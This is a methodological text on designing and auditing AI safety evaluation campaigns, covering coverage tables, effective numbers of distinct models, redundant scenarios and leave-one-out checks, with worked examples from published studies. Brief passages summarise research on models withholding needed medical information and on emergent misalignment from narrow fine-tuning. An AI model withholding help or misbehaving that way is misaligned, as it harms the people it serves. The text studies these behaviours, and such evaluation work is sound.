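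The most serious fault would not have shown up in call records alone. The provider cut off about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mid-sentence but reported the calls as successful. The scoring program treated the fragments as confident answers, which put the model last of the 15. It ranks sixth under another reading that the surviving text supports. Şenol and colleagues caught the fault with a truncation check, which flags replies that use up the length limit or break off obviously unfinished. They had specified the check before looking at the scores and applied it to every route. They left the model out of the confirmatory analysis because its rank was undetermined.

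Sample sizes can also differ widely between models even when completion rates are high. The calibration part of the honesty score compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, using only the questions it answered outright. The published rates imply about 2,175 such answers for GPT-4o mini but about 416 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which declined or hedged far more often. Şenol and colleagues report the number of answers beside each calibration score.

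### One study with coverage of 7% and 98%

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models withhold medical information that a user needs. In the main run, each model answered 60 scenarios ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses. A simple AI judge scored all of them, but the main results are based on a more detailed procedure in which Claude Opus 4.6 followed a protocol written by a physician. The registered plan called for this structured scoring on every main-run response, but only 245 (6.8%) received it.

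Gringras filled most of the gap with 540 scores from a pilot, although the plan had excluded pilot data. The combined data cover 353 of the 360 cells (combinations of model and scenario), or 98%, but for 42 of the 60 scenarios, each scored cell holds one response instead of the planned ten. The paper lists the missing scores and the use of pilot data in its table of deviations, so a reader can calculate coverage either way.

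All seven missing cells are for GPT-5.2. Six of them are in the eight scenarios about unequal access to care, so the study has structured scores for that model on only two scenarios in that category. Requiring minimum coverage for each model within each category would have flagged this.

Empty replies had a larger effect. Most scenarios came in pairs, one worded as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 doctor-worded requests and none of the 220 patient-worded ones. The omission score runs from 0 for a helpful reply to 4 for no engagement. When empty replies count as 4, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold 0.52 points more from doctors than from patients. The plan required leaving them out, and on that basis GPT-5.2 withholds 0.41 points more from patients.

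The first figure describes the service as the study ran it, since a doctor who receives an empty reply has received no help. The second describes what the model discloses when it does reply. Of the 86 empty replies in the main run, 85 had used the full output allowance of 2,048 tokens, so the study's own limit may have caused many of them. In such a case, the organisers should report both figures and base the gate on the one they fixed in advance.

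### Withholding a verdict

Cao and Wang's protocol applies its 80% rule for required evidence to each verdict separately. In a worked example with seven matched sentences, coverage is 0.857, or six sevenths. If another seventh of the required evidence were missing, coverage would fall to 0.714 and the protocol would return "Undetermined", however strong the remaining evidence. Applying the rule to each verdict prevents well-documented cases from offsetting poorly documented ones, as they could in a campaign-wide average.

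### Declaring a space of situations

To calculate content coverage, organisers must first list what they could have covered. The simplest list consists of categories of risk or behaviour. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) defined 37 behaviours in six categories, drawing on recorded AI incidents, experience of attacking deployed models, and the research literature. Their 904 scenarios include some from every category, but the numbers range from 75 for robustness to attack to 239 for manipulation of users. In an overall pass rate, manipulation therefore has more than three times the weight of robustness, which the study found to be a weakness across model families. A table of categories should give the number of scenarios in each, because a tick for "covered" would hide this difference.

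Another approach is to count the combinations of factor values that the scenarios cover. Suppose the invented campaign's organisers care about four factors: the kind of harm, the user's stated purpose, the length of the conversation and the language. If each factor has three possible values, there are 3⁴ = 81 full combinations, and 12 scenarios can cover at most 15% of them. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Four factors form six pairs, each with nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. One scenario covers six of these, and nine well-chosen scenarios cover all 54. The same 12 scenarios can therefore have content coverage of 15% when counted by full combinations or 100% when counted by pairs. Coverage of full combinations matters if failures appear only when particular values of three or four factors occur together.

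### Coverage measured inside the model

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, avoid some of this manual listing by measuring coverage from a model's internal activity. They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and record the numbers that the model's middle layers compute for each one. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which the prompts differ most. For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

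fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal state, μ is the average state over the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction. RACC has six measures based on these activations. For cluster coverage, the method sorts the calibration prompts into 32 groups of similar states, assigns each test prompt to the nearest group and reports the share of groups reached. For pair coverage, it reports the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions in which a single test prompt activates both above a threshold.

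Wei and colleagues tested the measures on three open models of about 7 billion parameters. They started with a suite of harmful prompts from one of two public collections, then added different kinds of prompts. They compared RACC with older measures that count activity in individual neurons. The table gives the average change in coverage.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
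|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron measures more than anything else did, so a team could inflate those figures with irrelevant tests. Harmless prompts barely changed RACC, but RACC is less resistant to repetition. On ORBench, reworded copies added about 60% as much coverage as new prompts, so a separate check is needed to confirm that scenarios are distinct.

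RACC also increased with the variety of prompts. When Wei and colleagues kept the suite at 100 prompts but drew them from five risk categories instead of two, the score rose by 21%. With ten categories, it rose by 52%.

The absolute figures are harder to use in a gate. With the same threshold, the initial SorryBench suite reached 48% of pairs in the Llama model and practically all of them in the Qwen model, so pair coverage could not register any improvement for Qwen. A fixed requirement such as 80% would fail the suite on Llama and pass it on Qwen for reasons unrelated to the quality of the prompts. The paper proposes setting the thresholds from each model's calibration data. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on models they can reach only through a provider.

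### Situations nobody listed

One objection to all of these measures is that a high score shows coverage only of the possibilities their designers thought of, and an experiment with RACC supports it. Wei and colleagues calibrated the method on two of ten harm categories, then scored suites that included both of those categories, one or neither. Coverage fell by 10% when a suite included only one and by 25% when it included neither. A suite that explored unlisted harms would therefore tend to score worse than one that stayed on the list, even if the unlisted harms were more dangerous. A suite with no prompts from the calibrated categories still kept three quarters of the score, so a fairly high result is weak evidence that a suite covers even the listed harms.

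One response is to take the list from outside the test team, as Petrova and Burden partly did with incident records. The list then depends less on the team's imagination, but incident records include only harms that have already happened and been reported. Petrova and Burden also favoured behaviours they could measure in conversation, and they acknowledge that the range of relevant behaviour remains underspecified.

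Organisers can also publish what their list of scenarios leaves out. Cao and Wang searched for one proposed kind of mechanism in a network and found none. They name the types of structure they did not search and treat them as untested. The search began with 36 candidate objects, but only 12 faced the decisive test, because the other 24 belonged to classes that failed an earlier screening. For the class that passed, they also built three networks with a known mechanism, and the search found it in all of them. Organisers of a campaign could similarly plant a known fault in a model and check whether their scenarios reveal it.

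Randomly sampling real use is a further safeguard because it can reveal situations that nobody listed. Li, Hays and colleagues' method for bounding the chance of a new kind of failure could then indicate how much remains undiscovered, but only for the use that the team sampled. Rare or future uses could still be missing. None of these safeguards turns a coverage figure into a share of all possible situations, so a gate on content coverage should always name the list it refers to.

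### What a coverage table should contain

A useful table gives the planned and obtained numbers for every unit and the worst case in each direction. Suppose the invented campaign loses nine cells from one scenario to provider errors and completes the rest.

| Measure | Planned | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,400 | 2,220 |
| Cells | 120 | 111 |
| Fewest models in any scenario | 10 | 1 |
| Fewest scenarios for any model | 12 | 11 |
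| Fewest scenarios shared by two models | 12 | 11 |
| Pairs of factor values reached | 54 | 54 |

The 92.5% total hides the problem shown in the third row. The table should also count losses by cause, with separate entries for refusals, truncated replies, provider errors and unscored outputs. It should identify the list of situations beside the content figure, along with the list's source and date, the number of scenarios in each category, and known omissions.

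*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of prediction methods for biomedical data, comes close to this. Of 4,072 planned entries, 95 (2.3%) lacked complete results. The paper breaks these down by method, subject area and cause, such as running out of memory or time. It also recalculates each method's average rank with every missing result counted as the worst. This shows whether a method ranks well partly because its failures were left out of the average.

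### What an audit of records cannot show

An auditor can recompute coverage only from the records the team kept. For the 245 main-run responses with structured scores, Gringras kept the omission scores but not the rest of the scoring records, so nobody can recalculate the results that depend on the missing records. Gringras also did not record why the provider ended each reply, so an auditor cannot tell whether the length limit or a content filter caused GPT-5.2's blank replies. Running the test again would not settle this, because the model or its settings may have changed.

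Gaps in a table can also come from errors in compiling it. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that its download program had picked the wrong results file for some models on a public leaderboard. Correcting the error changed 180 scores and filled 20 empty cells. Public scores are also sparse. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found only 7.6% of the cells filled. The table doesn't show whether an empty cell means that nobody ran the test or that somebody ran it and did not publish the result.

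Even complete records can be insufficient if they do not link results for the same item. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two images. Before distortion, an image classifier is right about both and confident about one. Afterwards, it is right about one, but not confident, and confidently wrong about the other. If the records do not identify the images, an auditor cannot tell whether the confident right answer became a confident error or merely lost its confidence. The organisers of the invented campaign would have the same problem if they stored only the totals for conditions A and B.

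## Measuring how distinct the models and scenarios are

A campaign can fill every cell in its coverage table and still provide less evidence than its size suggests. If five of ten models are versions of one model, their results largely repeat each other. The invented campaign checks for this problem with its distinctness gate, which requires an effective number of at least 3.

### Why ten models may not be ten tests

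Suppose condition A beats condition B on all ten models. If the models had little in common, this would be good evidence that A would also work on an eleventh. But AI companies train on much of the same public text, tune their models with similar methods and use similar architectures, so all ten models may respond to A for one shared reason.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work that Spiro cites. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

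*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models had more correlated errors if they shared a provider or a base architecture, or were similar in size. Even after controlling for these factors, pairs of more accurate models had more correlated errors. A campaign that picks the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than its range of companies would indicate.

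### Two formulas for the effective number

The simpler formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It is the correction that Kaur applied to families of prompts, used here for models. If k models have an average correlation of r, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula is based on the variance of an average. The average of k independent results has 1/k of the variance of a single result. If the results have a correlation of r, this fraction is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k instead. The effective number is how many independent models would give an average with the same variance. It equals k when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1.

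Ten models with an average correlation of 0.30 have an effective number of 10/3.7 = 2.7, so the invented campaign fails its gate. At a correlation of 0.25, the effective number is 10/3.25 = 3.1, and the campaign passes. Adding similar models would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation. At a correlation of 0.30, even a hundred models have an effective number of only 3.3.

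The other formula is the participation ratio. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is k when the variation is spread evenly over k directions, so it is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction. For a correlation matrix, it simplifies to the Kish formula with the average squared correlation in place of r. Squaring reduces a correlation of 0.30 to 0.09, so the participation ratio is usually higher than the Kish estimate. Ten models that all correlate at 0.30 have a participation ratio of 10/1.81 = 5.5.

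The same ten models would therefore fail the gate on the Kish formula and pass easily on the participation ratio. The invented campaign's plan does not specify a formula, so the calculations below assume its organisers froze the Kish formula. Pollanen showed that a single effective number generally cannot reproduce both error rates of a pass rule, so neither figure gives those rates.

### What 12 scenarios can establish

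The threshold of 3 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.26. The organisers must estimate this correlation from the models' scores on only 12 scenarios. If the true correlation between two models is 0.30, an estimate from 12 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.27. Averaging over all 45 pairs of models reduces the standard error only to about 0.12, because every pair uses the same 12 scenarios.

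The table shows how often the campaign would pass, assuming that scores are roughly normal and that all pairs of models are equally correlated.

| True correlation | True effective number | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.3 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 58% |
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.45 | 2.0 | 9% |

For models near the threshold, the gate is little better than chance. By Zhu and Zhang's 90% and 10% limits, it can distinguish four effective models from two, but not 3.1 from 2.7. Even with the best threshold, distinguishing correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 that reliably would take about 370 scenarios. A campaign this small would do better with an amber zone between roughly 2 and 4 effective models, where the organisers publish the estimate and its interval but make no general claim.

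### Re-analyses of errors across models

More test items make the estimates much more precise. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

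All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other collections of language questions, and 1.99 on a task that asked which of two answers was better. Changing the wording or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

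Ambiguity, as measured by human annotators' disagreement, accounts for little of the 0.391 average correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of disagreement, the average correlation dropped to 0.06. Questions can still be hard for every model in ways that human disagreement does not reveal.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On 20,001 questions, the participation ratio was 2.86. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families.

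The published figures of 2.18 and 2.86 come from different formulas, so they don't establish that the 17 image models were more varied than the nine judges. The table gives the results of both formulas for each study. The figures marked "about" follow from the published correlations.

| Study | Models | Average correlation | Kish formula | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | about 3.9 |
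| Bugaud | 17 | about 0.55 | about 1.7 | 2.86 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | about 1.2 | about 1.4 |

By either formula, the nine judges provided more independent information than the 17 image models. Keeping only one image model from each family would have preserved almost all of the image models' independent information, because eight models with a correlation of 0.53 also have a Kish effective number of about 1.7.

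### Models that write about the same patient

Some tasks have no right answers, so models' errors on them can't be correlated. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from ten families to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases. A therapist wrote the cases, each of which could support several reasonable interpretations. The team converted each of the 7,082 texts analyzed into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured how similar the texts were, and calculated an effective number of distinct texts from the eigenvalues of the similarity table. On average, the 16 models produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct texts per case.

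The effective number of 1.69 is low partly because texts about the same patient, in the same format and language, resemble each other whoever writes them. Even very different writers could not have come close to 16 on this measure. The team therefore also took 16 texts about the same case from a single model, which gave an effective number of 1.43. This is the relevant baseline for the 1.69. The difference of 0.26 is probably an underestimate, because the single model's prompts listed the therapeutic approaches in varying orders, which added some variety to its texts.

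The result also depends on the formula. Vega-Barbas and colleagues used an entropy-based formula. The largest eigenvalue made up 91% of the sum of the eigenvalues on average, so the participation ratio for the same texts would have been only about 1.2.

### Whether models of one family err alike

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found no clear evidence that models from the same family make more similar errors than models from different families. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged each model's error on each question over about 350 answers. The correlation between models' errors was 0.833 within families and 0.825 across them, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.36).

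The conflict with Bugaud is smaller than it looks, because the studies seem to define a family differently. Bugaud counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, while the Fermi study appears to group successive generations together. When Fortuna and Bertalanič compared only models of the same generation, they found a higher correlation, 0.871 against 0.824 (p = 0.02). This was one of many exploratory tests, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Bugaud's result.

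The related models in Bugaud's study were also unusually close to one another. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL models were made by further training the same 7-billion-parameter model, and two entries from another family were one model with different prompts. The related models in the Fermi study were mostly separate releases of different sizes.

The Fermi questions also made a family effect harder to detect. The right answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and every model tended to skew its estimates towards about a million. All the models therefore erred in the same direction on questions with extreme answers, which raised the correlation for every pair. Methods less sensitive to extreme values reduced the overall average correlation from 0.827 to between 0.64 and 0.67, but the published family comparison uses the inflated correlations.

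How strongly the same models correlate depends on the task. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models from the same family was higher than that between other pairs by 0.047 on the sentence task and by 0.109 on the task of choosing the better answer. The panel had only two same-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs on the sentence task all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number dropped from 2.18 to 1.93.

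Organisers should therefore treat lightly modified copies of one model as near-duplicates, but they cannot assume that models from different companies are distinct. None of these studies identifies the cause of the shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that similar training text, the way questions were written and mistakes in the answer key could all produce them. They flagged 29 questions with possibly wrong answers, but removing those questions changed the models' typical shared error by only about 5%.

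### Redundant scenarios

The same formulas work for scenarios if the organisers correlate the scenarios' results across models. The organisers can often spot near-duplicate wordings before the campaign starts, but they need results to find scenarios that rank the models in the same order despite looking different.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated participation ratios for 22 benchmarks and benchmark suites. One was a public leaderboard that averaged six scores for each of 4,576 models. The participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of independent scores, was 1.7. Two of the six scores, from a reasoning benchmark and a test of academic knowledge, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Categories with different names also overlapped. In a test of how well models call software functions, 20 categories reduced to seven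 groups. Three of the categories covered simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript and mostly measured one skill.

Organisers can group similar benchmarks using the method in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which compared 12 benchmarks. The method measures how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks the models, then merges the most similar benchmarks step by step. According to the paper, a redundant benchmark can still be useful as the representative of its group.

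The way scenarios are grouped can reverse a result. Suppose three of the invented campaign's 12 scenarios are wordings of one request, and condition A leads by 9 points on each of them and by 1.5 points on each of the other nine. The average lead over 12 scenarios is 3.4 points, above the 3-point threshold. If the three wordings count as one scenario, the average over ten is 2.25, below the threshold. The organisers therefore have to fix the grouping rule in advance. Duplicates also weaken the dropped-scenario gate, because removing one leaves the others in place.

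The rule for grouping scenarios should use the quantity that the campaign's claim is about. Two scenarios can rank ten models identically even though condition A helps in one and harms in the other. Merging them because their rankings match would hide the difference the campaign was meant to measure. The organisers should therefore group scenarios by content and by how A's advantage varies across models.

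Small tables also lower the participation ratio. Sha and Zhao give a baseline for completely unrelated results, TN/(T + N), where T is the number of tasks and N the number of models. For 12 scenarios and ten models, the baseline is 120/22, or about 5.5. A gate that required six effective scenarios on this measure would usually fail even if all 12 were unrelated.

The choice of models can reverse the measured correlation between two benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 models, it was −0.64. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes a similar problem. For most of its 133 benchmarks, another benchmark predicted the scores almost perfectly, but some unrelated benchmarks matched only because the few models tested on both were leading models, and the strongest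 of these did best on everything. The study accepted pairs with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative, about 1.3% of the time, so a search through 130 candidates could easily find a match by chance.

### Testing whether two models differ at all

Organisers may also want to know whether two models differ by more than repeated runs of the same model do. This matters when a provider may be serving one model under two names, or when a new version may have changed very little. The correlation between two models' scores cannot be used to tell, because it can be perfect even if one model always scores 20 points higher.

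A permutation test can. For two models in the invented campaign, it would work as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores in every scenario under each condition, and add up the sizes of the differences.
2. Within each scenario and condition, pool the 20 runs from both models and randomly reassign ten to each.
3. Recalculate the total, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
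4. Find the share of shuffled totals at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

If the two names refer to the same model and the runs are independent, the runs' labels are interchangeable, so the total with the real labels should look like the totals with shuffled labels. Testing all 45 pairs of models requires a stricter significance threshold for each pair, such as 0.05/45, or about 0.001.

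*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a test of this type on simpler data. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with the other models'. Claude Fable 5 gave more unusual answers than Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. When Parikh shuffled the two models' labels within each category 10,000 times, a gap that large appeared in less than 0.1% of the shuffles.

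Repeated runs can also show whether models have changed over time. Parikh compared answers from July with answers from September and October for 41 models. The two sets differed by 0.031 bits per category on a standard measure of distance. Two random halves of the same runs differed by nearly as much, 0.028 bits, so the comparison showed almost no sign of change.

Failing to find a difference or a resemblance does not prove that there is none. Parikh also looked for pairs of models that shared unusual answers more often than their general habits would predict, and found none among 5,460 pairs. But when Parikh pooled the models by family, 56 of 93 models had a relative as their closest match, compared with 43 expected by chance. Related models did resemble each other, but 96 one-word answers were too few to detect this in a single pair.

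Models can also pass a difference test easily and still add little independent information. Vega-Barbas and colleagues tested whether some models consistently departed further from the group than others. None of 99,999 random shuffles matched the real pattern, yet the 16 models produced the equivalent of only 1.69 distinct texts. A distinctness gate therefore should not count a significant difference between models as evidence of independence.

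### Which correlation a gate should use

Error correlation is the right measure when the models act as judges or the claim is about accuracy. Agreement between answers is less informative, because models that are usually right will usually agree. Two models with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time will give the same answer on at least 81% of questions.

For open-ended behaviour, organisers can compare whole texts, but the comparison may pick up style instead of content. In Parikh's pilot, a measure of this type ranked ERNIE 4.5 as the most unusual model, mainly because of the length and formatting of its replies. When it had to answer in one word, it ranked in the more conventional half of the models.

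The invented campaign's claim is about the advantage of condition A over condition B, so its gate should correlate that advantage across scenarios. Noise can seriously lower this correlation. If a model behaves as intended in about 70% of runs, the difference between ten runs of A and ten of B has a standard error of about 20 points. Suppose A's true advantage varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten exact copies of one model would have a measured correlation of only about 0.19 and an effective number of 3.7, so they would pass the gate.

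To catch this, the organisers can split each model's runs in half and correlate the two halves. If different models correlate about as strongly as two halves of the same model, there is no evidence in the data that the models are distinct. More runs would also help. With 100 runs per condition, the ten copies would correlate at about 0.70 and have an effective number of 1.4, but the campaign would need 24,000 runs instead of 2,400.

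A high correlation may also mean either that the models share a quirk or that condition A has a real effect that would appear in almost any model but is stronger in some scenarios than in others. The effective number cannot distinguish these explanations. Subtracting each scenario's average does not help, because if the ten models' scores vary equally, the subtraction forces the average correlation to −1/9 and the Kish formula then divides by zero. The organisers would need to test whether the effect persists in models that they have good reason to think are different, such as models trained on different text.

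An effective number from a published study cannot replace these measurements, because it describes particular models on particular tasks. Kohli's narrow interval of 2.07 to 2.31 accounts only for variation in the choice of questions. The correlations between individual judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a different panel could have a quite different effective number. Whether a model is an outlier also depends on the other models in the panel. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that GPT-4o departed furthest from the group in 67% of runs in an earlier trial with three models, but in 20% of runs in the panel of 16.

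## Testing whether a result survives dropping one scenario

An average over 12 scenarios can pass a gate because of a single scenario. The invented campaign's dropped-scenario gate uses a leave-one-scenario-out test to catch this.

### The procedure

1. Before any data exist, the organisers fix the list of scenarios, the result they will recompute and the pass rule.
2. After the runs, they calculate the result on all the scenarios.
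3. They remove one scenario completely, including every model's runs under both conditions, and repeat the analysis from the beginning.
4. They put that scenario back, remove the next one, and continue until each has been left out once.
5. They apply the pass rule to every recomputed result and record which removal gave the worst one.

Repeating the whole analysis after dropping a scenario matters when an early step uses all the scenarios. For example, if the organisers exclude models with a low overall score, the dropped scenario could still affect the result because its scores influenced which models stayed in.

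Suppose condition A beats condition B by 2 points in eleven scenarios and by 30 points in the twelfth.

| Scenarios included | Average advantage of A | At least 3 points? |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 4.3 | Yes |
| All but one of the 2-point scenarios | 4.5 | Yes |
| All but the 30-point scenario | 2.0 | No |

The campaign fails, although 11 of the 12 recomputed averages are above the threshold. If n scenarios have an average of m, removing one with an advantage of x changes the average to

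m − (x − m)/(n − 1)

With 12 scenarios and an average advantage of 4.3 points, the gate fails if any scenario has an advantage of more than 19 points, because dropping that scenario brings the average of the other 11 below 3. The mean of the 12 recomputed averages always equals the full result, so if the full result is below 3, at least one recomputed average is too, and the campaign cannot pass.

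### Four pass rules

The most lenient rule is that the difference must keep the same sign after every removal. The campaign above would pass, because A is still ahead by 2 points without the large scenario. Passing this rule is enough to claim that A is better on average, but not that it is better by at least 3 points. That stronger claim needs the rule the organisers froze, under which the threshold must hold after every removal.

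A campaign that compares models can require the ranking to hold when one scenario is dropped. The plan then has to specify whether the complete order must stay the same, only the top model must stay the same, or the new ranking must have a minimum correlation with the original. The measure should be as detailed as the claim, as with Zhu and Zhang's judge.

The last option is to require the go or no-go decision to stay the same whenever a scenario is dropped, which means rerunning every gate after each removal. In the invented campaign, the organisers would also recalculate the effective number of models from the remaining 11 scenarios each time. That estimate is very noisy near its threshold, so requiring it to pass 12 more times would stop many sound campaigns. The rule suits campaigns that pass their other gates by a wide margin.

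A failure can also depend on a single scenario. If A leads by 4 points in eleven scenarios and trails by 20 in the twelfth, its average lead is 2.0 points and the campaign fails, but it would pass without the twelfth scenario. The organisers should not overturn the failure for this reason, since the twelfth scenario may have exposed a real harm, and in a test of dangerous behaviour one bad scenario can be enough reason to stop.

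### The jackknife standard error

The same 12 recomputed averages also give the jackknife standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary if the organisers drew new scenarios of the same kind. If m₍ᵢ₎ is the average without scenario i, and m̄ is the average of all the m₍ᵢ₎, the standard error is

√[ ((n − 1)/n) × Σ(m₍ᵢ₎ − m̄)² ]

Eleven of the recomputed averages are 0.21 above 4.33 and one is 2.33 below it. The squared differences add up to 5.94, and the standard error is √(5.94 × 11/12) = 2.33 points. For a simple average, this equals the ordinary standard error, so the jackknife is more useful for complicated results that have no simple formula.

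A standard error does not show whether one scenario decided the result. In a second hypothetical campaign, A leads by 12 points in six scenarios and trails by 3.4 in the other six. The average is again 4.3 and the standard error is again 2.3, but dropping any one scenario leaves an average of at least 3.6, so the result passes the gate. In both campaigns, a 95% interval for the average advantage runs from slightly below zero to more than 9 points, so the second result is still very uncertain even though it does not depend on one scenario.

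A campaign can also fail this test when the evidence that A is better is very strong. If A leads by 2.95 points in eleven scenarios and by 3.8 in the twelfth, the average lead is 3.02 with a standard error of only 0.07. Without the twelfth scenario, the average drops to 2.95, which is below the threshold, so the campaign fails. Organisers therefore need to report both figures.

### Published checks

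*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven public safety benchmarks, using about 200 items from each. Hu ranked five of the models, then repeated the ranking leaving out one benchmark at a time. The order by F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, was the same every time. So was the order by error direction, which shows whether a model is more likely to flag harmless content or miss harmful content.

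The ranking by calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was less stable and changed in five of the seven removals. Without a benchmark called Aegis, its correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.70, because Mistral-7B had its largest calibration error on Aegis and moved from fourth place to second. The F1 scores of neighbouring models differed by at least 0.03, whereas the two best average calibration errors differed by 0.001. A gate on the complete order would therefore have passed for F1 and failed for calibration, on the same models and items.

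Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to have this effect and ranked the models by their average increase in misbehaviour. Whichever dataset they removed, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.905 with the full ranking. With eight models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.976, and reversing three neighbours gives 0.905. Four models in the middle scored between 0.197 and 0.236, so some reordering among them was likely.

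Dropping any single dataset could not have changed which model ranked first. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and the next model scored 0.306. For one dataset to account for that lead, the two models' scores on it would have to differ by about 3.4, far more than the scale allows.

The correlations are also high partly because each reduced ranking uses 12 of the 13 datasets behind the full one. Domingues and colleagues therefore also compared rankings from single datasets, which share no training data. The average correlation was 0.80, but the correlation between the mathematics and medical rankings was only 0.33. The overall ranking does not depend on any one dataset, but it would poorly predict how the models respond to a particular kind of training.

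*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied the test to a final decision. The study compared the internal representations of language models with three datasets of brain recordings. A comparison counted as evidence of alignment only if it passed four gates, beat a set of controls and was replicated. None of the 146 comparisons qualified, and the result was the same when Jia dropped any one of the datasets.

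The negative result gains little support from surviving the removal of a dataset. The rule judges each comparison separately, so removing some comparisons could not have made any others pass. One dataset supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons, so removing it left only 12. Jia could not leave out one recording session at a time, because each dataset had only one usable unit at that stage of the analysis.

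Removing controls was a more useful test because it could have changed the outcome. A model's features had to predict brain activity better than the best of several controls, one of which used the same features shifted in time. When Jia removed the time-shifted control, 4 of 414 comparisons passed the first gate, up from none, but still no comparison passed all four gates. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four, so it was possible to meet them.

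Leaving out a benchmark can also keep it from affecting its own rating. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates each benchmark partly by the ability of the models tested on it, and estimates that ability from all the other benchmarks.

### Searching for the most damaging removal

Removing one scenario out of 12 can change an average considerably. Removing one item out of thousands hardly ever does, so a harder test for large datasets is to check whether removing some small set of items would change the result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test for leaderboards based on votes.

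On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these leaderboards, a user sends a prompt to two models and votes for the better answer. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into a score θ for each model, such that

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Trying every possible removal is infeasible. *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, gives the example of removing 57 votes from about 57,000, which can be done in more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways.

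Huang and colleagues avoid this search by giving each vote a weight, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if it doesn't. They calculate how quickly the gap between two models would change if the weight of vote n moved slightly away from 1. This rate is the vote's influence, ψₙ. They then assume that the gap keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches 0, and that the effects of several removals add up:

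gap after removal ≈ gap before removal − Σψₙ over the removed votes

The most damaging set is then the votes with the largest influence. In this kind of model, a vote tends to have more influence if its outcome was unexpected, such as a leading AI model losing to a weak one.

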